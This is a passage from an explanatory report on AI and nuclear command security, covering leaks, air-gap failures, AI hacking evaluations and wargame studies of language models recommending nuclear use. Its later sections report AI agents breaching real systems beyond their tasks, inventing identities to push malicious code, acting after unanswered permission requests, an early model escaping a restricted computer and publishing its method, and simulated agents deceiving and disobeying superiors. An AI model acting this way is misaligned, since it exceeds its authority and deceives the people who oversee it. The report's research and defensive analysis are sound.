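An AI could still make this material more dangerous. Reporters needed a lot of time to sift two million documents, but an AI could do it much faster, compare plans from different years and identify the companies that install a base's alarms. It could also use names and job titles to write believable messages to employees. The most useful data for that purpose may have come from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on government employees. In 2014 hackers entered its systems with a contractor's login and stayed for at least 14 months. According to the GAO's 2018 report, they took background information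 on 21 million people, collected for security clearances. Such files can reveal debts or family troubles, which could help someone choose which insiders to bribe or blackmail.

None of this amounts to launch authority, the legal and practical power to order the use of nuclear weapons. The legal power belongs to the president and can't be copied from a file. The practical power depends on current codes and on crews who accept the order. A building plan stolen in 2020 may still be accurate, but a presidential identity code stolen the same day would no longer work. There is no sign of a current code in any of these leaks.

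Blair wrote that a Minuteman missile is "indifferent about the code's source", so it would respond to a correct signal from a hacker just as it would to one from its crew. The same is true of any machine that checks codes, so the danger lies in the few places where people create, store and send the codes. None of the known break-ins came close to those places.

### How an air gap can fail

Governments often answer questions about hacking by saying that their nuclear systems are air-gapped. Britain's defence ministry told the New Statesman this about Trident, its submarine-launched missile system. But factories have to build an isolated system and technicians have to repair it and update its software, and each of those jobs brings something in from outside.

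Attackers can get in through suppliers. BetaNews' *Security experts warn about UK's nuclear Trident submarines* (2017) describes a report by the British American Security Information Council, a research group, which warned that malicious software could enter a submarine's systems during manufacture or a software update. Tampering isn't limited to computers. Starting in the late 1970s, Soviet agents altered 16 electric typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad so that they transmitted every keystroke. The Americans found out only because a friendly intelligence service told them. The Defense Science Board cited this case and also warned that counterfeit parts had become widespread in Pentagon equipment.

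Removable media are another way into a network. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military computer, which led to what the board called a significant compromise of classified networks. That may have been an accident, but an insider could do the same thing deliberately, and a maintenance worker has a good excuse for connecting a device.

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the most famous attack on an isolated nuclear site. It sabotaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The plant's control computers were cut off from the internet, and investigators generally think the worm came in on removable drives. It made the centrifuges run at speeds that damaged them while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted it.

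Stuxnet showed that a capable attacker can cross an air gap and deceive the people on the other side. Its false readings are particularly relevant to nuclear warning, where officers also judge a situation mostly from screens. But sabotaging equipment is easier than launching a missile. The worm only had to wear out some centrifuges, which didn't require a secret code or the cooperation of two people with keys. Even so, its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, which probably took a government's spies and engineers years to gather and test.

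An AI could help with some of that work, for example by studying stolen manuals or writing the code. It would have much more trouble crossing the air gap itself, as A.L.I.E. does in *The 100*. Today's most capable AI models need powerful, specialised computers, and the old machines in a launch centre couldn't run one. The AI would have to send in a small program with its instructions already written, and it couldn't correct a mistake from outside. An air gap therefore hampers an AI as much as a human hacker, and perhaps more, because the AI also needs a person to carry the program in.

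### What secrecy hides

Secrecy can make nuclear systems look either safer or more dangerous than they are. In the early 1990s, someone who knew everything in the public record about the Navy's transmitter would have been too confident in it, because the hole in its defences wasn't public. If they had then heard about the hole but not about the new rule for submarine crews, they would have been too worried.

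Officials also have reasons to play down a breach, and a government may stay quiet about a foreign spy in a classified network so that it can watch what the spy does. Criminals and security companies have the opposite incentive, since a frightening story helps them sell stolen data or protection. The public hears most about ransomware because extortion depends on publicity. A state that had copied something from a nuclear command system would try to keep the theft secret.

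Successful defences are just as hard to see. Blair wrote that hackers were "constantly bombarding" American nuclear networks, but there is no public count of these attempts, and no way to tell which came from teenagers and which from a foreign intelligence service. Without that information, the lack of a known break-in at a launch system can't be used to estimate how likely one is. It could mean that many skilled attackers have failed, that few have tried, or that one has succeeded and is waiting.

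## Tests of how well AI can break into secured systems

Controlled tests avoid some of the problems of secrecy because the testers record failed attacks as well as successful ones. In 2026, testers found that AI models were improving at hacking faster than expected. No published test has used a nuclear command system, so the relevance of the results to a missile launch depends on how closely the tested systems resemble nuclear command systems.

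### Mythos and the 72.4% figure

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it considered too good at hacking to release publicly. The company gave the model to selected organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix security flaws in important software before similar models became widely available.

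*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of its own model. Testers put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and asked the model to find a security flaw. It read the code, ran experiments and usually needed no further help. It found zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and web browser. Engineers with no security training asked it for a way to take over a program and had a working one the next morning.

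To make use of a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. Anthropic's earlier models were good at finding flaws but could rarely write exploits. The most quoted figure about Mythos, a 72.4% success rate, measures exploit writing.

The figure comes from a test on Firefox 147, an old version of the web browser. Anthropic describes the test in Mythos's system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Mythos received 50 groups of crashes that an earlier model had found and had five attempts starting from each group. To succeed, it had to use a flaw to read a secret and copy it elsewhere. It did this in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had done this twice in several hundred attempts.

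The 72.4% success rate comes from a test that was easier than breaking into a secured computer. Mythos didn't have to find the flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Mythos could exploit four different flaws in all, but almost all of its 181 successes relied on the same two.

Its score varied widely in other tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took control through 21 of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, with the security defences switched on. With the defences off and two hours for each flaw, it succeeded with 157 of a broader set of 898 known flaws, or 17%. Many of the 898 probably can't be exploited by anyone. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that about 65% can, which would raise the success rate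 to 27%. Because the results depend so much on which flaws are chosen, none of these percentages can be applied to a missile system.

### What a 27-year-old flaw shows

Mythos also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. The flaw could have let an attacker crash a machine over the internet, but not take control of it. Anthropic ran about a thousand searches of OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total. The search that found this flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed.

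The flaw's age is more worrying for nuclear systems than its effect. Experts had examined OpenBSD for decades without finding the flaw, and far fewer people have examined the software in a missile launch centre. Mythos can also find flaws in programs whose source code is secret, but an attacker would first have to steal a copy. A crash could stop a command system from passing on a genuine order, which would threaten the "always" half of the old rule.

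Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers, and it wrote the exploit without help. It did worse against Linux, which runs much of the internet. In several thousand scans, it found flaws that an attacker could reach remotely, but it couldn't exploit any of them because Linux has several layers of defence.

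Carlini and colleagues conclude that AI will weaken defences that rely on "friction rather than hard barriers". The sealed code card in a crew's safe is a hard barrier, but the age of the Minuteman equipment, which Major Picinni called "protection through antiquity", is mostly friction. An AI with the manuals could quickly learn how an obsolete computer works, which is tedious for a person.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its Mythos model sound formidable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the company's claims against about fifteen sets of tests and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, mainly in writing exploits. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear, because organisations were spending much more to look for them. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised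 four false alarms.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Taking over a whole network requires many steps, such as finding machines, stealing passwords and moving from one part of the network to another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks to see whether a model can complete such an attack by itself.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
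|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (a weakly defended company) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (a site with industrial equipment) | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (a well-secured company) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
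| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's test The Last Ones requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also by AISI, reports that Mythos was the first model to finish it. The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos failed another test, Cooling Tower, but that is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers.

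Within weeks, a later version had completed Cooling Tower too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need for them. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

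Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, whose office, management and research systems are in separate sections, and its designers did not intentionally leave a way in. An attacker has to gain administrative control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and $168 to gain this control, and that both Astra models carried out their own security research in the process. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

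Several conditions favoured the models. They ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The network lacked recent security updates, some of Windows' protections were off, and no security team was watching. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a mistake in the set-up also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without a login. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately.

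Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. And in the Pentagon's own weapon tests, defenders mostly failed to notice the attacks.

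For nuclear systems, the models' starting position in these tests matters more than the lack of defenders. The models were already connected to the network they attacked, whereas an outsider would first have to get into an isolated one. An insider or an infected device could provide that access, and Zero Energy gives some idea of what might happen next.

AI has also found new flaws in software that real organisations use. In September 2026, the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a zero-day in the latest version of a widely used database, which the model exploited to run its own code on the server. But the model solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that it had no success against fully hardened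 targets.

OpenAI nevertheless rated the model "Critical" for hacking. A model qualifies if it can write working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The disagreement may partly be about the word "hardened", which people apply both to a simulated company like Zero Energy and to systems that no AI is known to have broken into.

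These results also strengthen the case that AI will mainly help weak attackers reach the Defense Science Board's middle tiers, since a model can now find unknown flaws for a few hundred dollars. Haigh expects models as capable as Astra to become available for anyone to download during 2027, and a developer's safeguards would be much easier to remove from a downloaded model.

### The test on classified American systems

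The strongest claim about AI and military networks came from Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force.

Later that month an unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test Mythos on highly sensitive systems. The model found some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

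The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stresses that the agencies were probing their own networks and that nobody had broken in from outside. Warner cited the exercise to argue that developers should have to submit powerful models for testing before release.

The two accounts differ on what happened within hours, and neither includes any numbers. By the official's account, Mythos may have found flaws quickly and exploited them later, or not at all. Warner was repeating what General Rudd had told him, and a briefing about flaws could easily have become a story about break-ins. But Rudd was in a position to know, and the official didn't deny that Mythos had eventually got into some of the systems.

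The public also doesn't know which systems the agencies tested. Classified systems include email, personnel files and intelligence databases as well as parts of NC3, and neither account mentions nuclear weapons. The NSA reportedly generates the president's identity codes, so a flaw in its network could matter even if the test included no launch systems. However, there is no public evidence that the test included the machines that produce those codes.

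No one has said how much access Mythos had at the start, either. An AI can't reach an isolated network over the internet, so the testers must have connected it to any such network themselves. If they also gave it a user's login, the exercise would show what a malicious insider, rather than a hacker abroad, could do with an AI's help.

Even under the most alarming interpretation, the exercise doesn't show that Mythos could launch a missile, because reading secret files doesn't supply a valid order or a crew to carry it out. The exercise does give reason to doubt that a system is secure just because it is classified. The government could settle much of the argument by publishing how the testers set up the exercise, without naming any systems.

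### Break-ins outside the laboratory

Hackers have already used AI in real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude model to spy on organisations around the world. The group tried to break into about thirty targets, including government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made the main decisions. The AI also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

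More AI-assisted attacks followed in 2026. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among the recent targets. The attack on the British department, the Department for Work and Pensions, left some of its online services unavailable for days, according to Engadget.

People chose the targets in all these cases, but AI agents have sometimes broken into systems that nobody asked them to attack. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government didn't find out until September. Its prime minister called the incident unacceptable but said it had done little direct harm.

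Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July. The blogger onyxdigital writes in *It was in the system card* that Anthropic's models got into real organisations' systems through weak passwords and unprotected web pages, without exploiting any complex flaws. The break-ins are therefore stronger evidence of the agents' willingness to exceed their task than of their skill.

AI agents have also exceeded the limits set for them in tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI says that AISI found 19 such cases in an exercise that began on 25 July. Two involved an OpenAI model, and onyxdigital attributes the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several identities and tried to persuade a real volunteer software maintainer to approve malicious code. According to Socket, GPT-6 Astra tried similar tricks in simulations and sometimes went ahead after asking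 for permission and getting no reply.

That kind of deception could get malicious code into a supplier's software, which is one way to reach a system behind an air gap. But a public software project is a much easier target than a missile contractor, and an invented online identity would not pass a security clearance.

An early version of Mythos escaped from a restricted computer after a simulated user told it to break out and contact the researcher in charge. It gained broad internet access, contacted the researcher, and then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. The computer was already connected to a few online services, so it wasn't air-gapped, which made the escape a weaker test of isolation.

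Anthropic believes that early versions of Mythos misbehaved because they were trying to complete a task by unacceptable means, and that they had no hidden goal. If so, the model was unlike Skynet, but a similar agent could still make a crisis worse. It might break into a military network to get something it needed, and the victim might mistake the break-in for the start of an attack. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm through such misbehaviour from "very low" to "low".

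### What AI does for defenders

Owners of software can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found 271 security flaws with Mythos before releasing version 150 of the browser, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that an attacker would have to combine some of them with other flaws to take over the browser. Fixing any one flaw in such a chain can be enough to stop an attack.

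Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws it had found. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. In a test reported in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to produce its first exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already disclosed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours.

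Nuclear forces would struggle to patch their systems quickly. Crews have to travel to the Minuteman sites even to change the codes, and engineers have to check that an update won't stop a missile from working when ordered. The forces have more time because their systems are isolated from outside networks, so an attacker who has an exploit still needs a way to deliver it.

Rushed repairs can also cause failures. In November 2026, several large organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA, had technology outages within a week. The Associated Press reported that the director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on efforts to fix flaws found by AI. There was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. A rushed repair to a warning network could leave officers without data, and they might wonder whether an enemy had cut it off.

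Mathematical proof, which a computer can check at every step, offers a more lasting defence. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to be so slow to write that those for the core of a single operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

A proof covers only the stated property. It might show that a program can never make a certain kind of memory error, but it can't prevent an officer from revealing a password. Proofs could still suit nuclear systems well. A program that checks a launch code is probably much smaller than a web browser and changes less often, so there would be less to prove and fewer proofs to redo. Sentinel's designers could still use such proofs because much of the missile's software is unfinished.

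### How the tests compare with a launch

To launch a missile, an intruder would have to get through several layers of security, and the tests cover some much better than others.

| What the intruder needs | Closest public test or incident | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to an office network | Real break-ins in 2025 and 2026 | AI got in, sometimes through weak passwords |
| Control of a well-secured network | Zero Energy | Success in every completed run, from a favourable start |
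| Control of industrial machinery | Cooling Tower | Success in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Entry to a classified network | The Mythos exercise | Flaws found within hours, starting access unknown |
| A way across an air gap | An attempt to plant code in public software | No known crossing by an AI |
| Current codes for the order and the missiles | Theft of a stored password in Zero Energy | No known test on launch codes |
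| Officers in two launch centres who turn their keys | None | Unknown |

The tests are most easily misread when applied to the codes. To win at Zero Energy, a model had to recover an administrator's password, stored in scrambled form on the network. That skill would not help an intruder get a code from a card in a safe. But if an intruder could use a network to reach the matching codes, held where officers write genuine orders, the task would be quite similar to Zero Energy. The public doesn't know how well the military has isolated those codes.

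Mythos also found mistakes in widely used encryption software, some of which could let an attacker forge a digital certificate or read private messages. The mistakes were in how particular programs implemented the encryption, and the underlying mathematics was sound. Military links use their own equipment, which may contain similar errors, but an attacker who read a link's traffic before a launch wouldn't find the unlocking code, because nobody would have sent it yet.

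A real intruder would also get fewer attempts. The models in AISI's tests could fail and try again for hours without anyone responding. A missile crew that received an order with the wrong codes would probably report it, and the military would start looking for the sender.

AI's progress in breaking into simulated networks is more relevant to the risk of an AI deceiving officers than to the risk of it launching missiles directly, because an intruder can plant false warning data without launch codes. Officers might still catch the false data by checking a sensor that the intruder hadn't reached.

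## Experiments on AI advice and human judgement in nuclear crises

An AI could mislead officers who already relied on it for advice without breaking into a warning network. Several research groups have therefore given language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, the role of a leader or adviser in an imaginary nuclear crisis and recorded their choices. Political scientists have separately tested how readily people accept wrong advice from a machine.

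### Simulated nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe an early, often-cited test. Eight simulated nations, all controlled by the same model, interacted for 14 turns of one day each. On every turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the model that its decisions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation.

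All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated later. Nuclear strikes were rare among the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of the four, with nuclear strikes making up 0.21% of its actions when the simulation began in peace. Because the eight nations took hundreds of actions in two weeks, that averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes per simulation.

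The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had no such training, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear. It once justified an attack by writing "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues warn that it doesn't represent the models companies sell. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting concern is that the models often escalated suddenly, with no pattern that would have let the researchers predict it.

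Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, studied AI agents that could take a catastrophic step by themselves, such as ordering a nuclear strike. They ran 14,400 simulations, set in wars and laboratories, with 12 models. Some agents took the step without being pushed towards it, and some were deceptive. Better reasoning often made this behaviour more likely.

Xu and colleagues also found that agents could disobey their instructions and a superior's commands. Telling an agent to wait for permission is therefore a poor substitute for a lock that only a person can open.

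### Crisis games between rival models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games in a setting loosely based on the Cold War. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

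The models used nuclear weapons in most games. Claude fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, at least once in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's move with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and misunderstandings. In those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes.

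GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it used nuclear weapons once in six games and lost to every rival. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of its eight games against other models. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one test may be aggressive in another. He acknowledges, however, that the games with deadlines also involved different crises, and that something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

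The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when they were losing. The scoring partly explains this. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Deaths didn't affect the score. A real leader may accept a loss to avoid a war, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, but a player in this game had little reason to.

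The models also misled one another. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the conflict became more dangerous, it usually went further than it had announced. The rules allowed bluffing, so this shows that a model can deceive an opponent in a crisis, but it isn't evidence that the model would deceive the officials it was advising.

### Asking the same question five times

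*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, tested models as advisers in 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. Seventy-six concern a crisis or war, and the rest are about building nuclear weapons, stopping others from building them, or agreeing to limit them. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers.

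In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat rather than use. Although Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation, it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Claude never recommended nuclear use.

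The models often gave different advice when the researchers repeated a question. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear recommendations came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear advice. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite recommendation.

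Advice also depended on the country. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers for North Korea included a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But planners also use wargames to predict what an enemy will do, so if a model exaggerated North Korea's readiness to use nuclear weapons, American planners who relied on it might expect an attack that wasn't coming.

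It is hard to say whether any of these rates is too high, because human experts didn't answer the same questions. Jensen and colleagues note that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in an earlier wargame about a US-China conflict, though that game had no nuclear options. Their own multiple-choice format left out useful moves such as sending a private message or asking for more information. When they let the models reject the listed options in a sample of crisis prompts, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers.

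### Why one model can look peaceful or reckless

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a game designed so that launching nuclear weapons always wins. The model advises a country called Alpha, whose enemy has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate. It chooses only the last move, after nine rounds have taken place. The model is told that Alpha's leaders expect to win, but it is told nothing about civilians or morality.

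In the version where Alpha was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English version in which Alpha was winning and told it to reason in English, it launched in 93% of runs. When told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37%. The same English prompt with no instruction about reasoning language had led to a launch in 40% of runs, so the apparently harmless instruction to reason in English more than doubled the rate.

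Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries associations with suffering that English writing lacks. The model's reasoning in Japanese often included moral objections to a strike but never mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Whatever the explanation, a defence ministry that tested an AI adviser only in English would know little about the advice it would give after reasoning in Japanese.

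The studies also count different things, so their headline rates aren't comparable.

| Study | What the model decided | What the researchers counted | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Several actions per turn for each nation | Share of all actions | 0% to 0.21%, but about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| Payne | One move per turn, for up to 40 turns | Share of a model's games with at least one use | 64% to 86% |
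| Touchent | The last move of a game | Share of runs, in English with Alpha already winning | 0% to 100%, depending on the model |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation | Share of answers | 0% to 1.9% |

Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model had many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A model with an independent 2% chance of using one on each turn would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules. Payne's models competed for territory against a rival that was also escalating, and they could choose a limited nuclear strike. The models in the benchmark gave one piece of advice about a crisis, had no score to improve, and had one option covering all kinds of nuclear use.

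All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's test, and recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its benchmark answers. A claim that GPT-5.2 is peaceful or warlike therefore means little without a description of the test.

### Whether better instructions solve the problem

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that such results have caused too much alarm. They repeated the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral 7B, and tried some simple changes. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%, and nuclear strikes disappeared.

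These are large effects for changes that any user could make, and they show that a model's first answer isn't fixed. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, with ten runs of each version. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model could have scored well by ignoring a real threat. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much calmer, a careless or hostile user could presumably make it more aggressive just as easily. Jensen and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by eight percentage points.

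Jensen and colleagues ran the benchmark at a temperature of 1, and a lower setting might also reduce the disagreements in it. The model would then be more likely to repeat its answer, but the answer could still be wrong. Consistency might even make bad advice more convincing, because an officer who asked three times and got the same reply could take the repetition as confirmation.

### The models didn't have to find the weapons

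In all of these experiments, the researchers gave the model the option to launch nuclear weapons, either as an item on a list or as an action the agent could take. The models didn't have to enter a classified network, obtain a code or persuade a crew to turn its keys, so the experiments didn't test whether an AI could do any of these things.

The results also don't show that a model would seek nuclear weapons for purposes of its own. A nation in Rivera and colleagues' game could acquire them, but the model playing that nation was pursuing goals the researchers had given it. The results are most relevant to delegation, where a government would let a model act on its own choices, and to deception, where people might act on a model's bad advice. Payne writes that nobody proposes giving language models nuclear decisions, so for now the advice matters more.

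### When people trust a machine too much

The danger from bad advice depends on how people respond to it. Automation bias makes people accept a machine's mistakes, so an officer might believe in an attack that isn't happening. People also commonly make the opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is good. An officer might then ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

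In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries trusted AI advice too much or too little. Participants had to identify aircraft, sometimes with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about it were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A little familiarity may be riskier than none. Many senior officials probably have about that much, since they use chatbots without having studied how the models fail.

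Military training seems to help people judge AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group judged AI more accurately and was less prone to automation bias. The study describes this as the first direct experimental evidence about automation bias in a military population. The result is reassuring about the warning centres, where trained officers assess the data, but less so about the president and the civilian advisers on the emergency call, who may have no such training. Even a well-trained operator can't correct every mistake, and the study points out that a failure can begin with senior commanders, for example if they decide to rely on a flawed system.

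Deciding whether to start a nuclear war is much harder than identifying aircraft in a survey. A virtual-reality exercise called the Nuclear Biscuit, designed by the researchers Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, comes closer to the real situation. The participant plays an American president who hears that missiles are on the way and has only minutes to choose a response. The exercise recreates the time pressure that the surveys lack, and it can show how people handle a frightening warning. But its advisers are human, so it can't show whether people would be more or less sceptical of a warning from a machine.

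Petrov's rejection of his computer's warning in 1983 is a hopeful precedent, but he already had reasons to distrust the warning. An officer would have fewer reasons to distrust a warning of a plausible attack from an AI system that had been right for years.

### Influence without a recommendation

A president probably wouldn't let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders value their control over these weapons, and a president might well ignore a program that openly recommended a strike. But automation bias could still matter, because the president also has to decide what is happening and relies on other people's reports for that.

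AI can affect those reports long before they reach the president. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) argues that leaders may not realise AI has shaped their view of a crisis. The retired general, who earlier rejected the idea of an American dead hand, is now less worried about automated launch, because governments can see that danger and forbid it. He worries more about ordinary systems around the nuclear forces, such as software that analyses drone images or a chatbot that helps staff summarise a problem.

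For example, image software might wrongly label a group of trucks as mobile missile launchers. A language model could include the label in a summary of the day's intelligence, and an analyst might use the summary to write a briefing for the president. Nothing in the briefing would show that the label came from AI, so even a president who completely distrusted AI could believe it.

Shanahan calls the result "false confidence". He also warns that errors can spread from one connected system to another. This could undermine the American practice of confirming an attack with two independent sources. Two reports based on the same mislabelled image might seem to support each other, and officers would then become more certain of an attack.

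The experiments on automation bias don't test this situation, because their participants know when advice comes from a machine. A person can't correct for a bias towards AI without knowing that AI was involved. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear options. This safeguard would take little effort, although an analyst may not know how every report was produced.

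He bases his warning on experience and cites no case in which hidden AI misled a nuclear decision-maker. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state planned to put AI directly into its launch decisions or command systems. Indirect use was already growing. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees.

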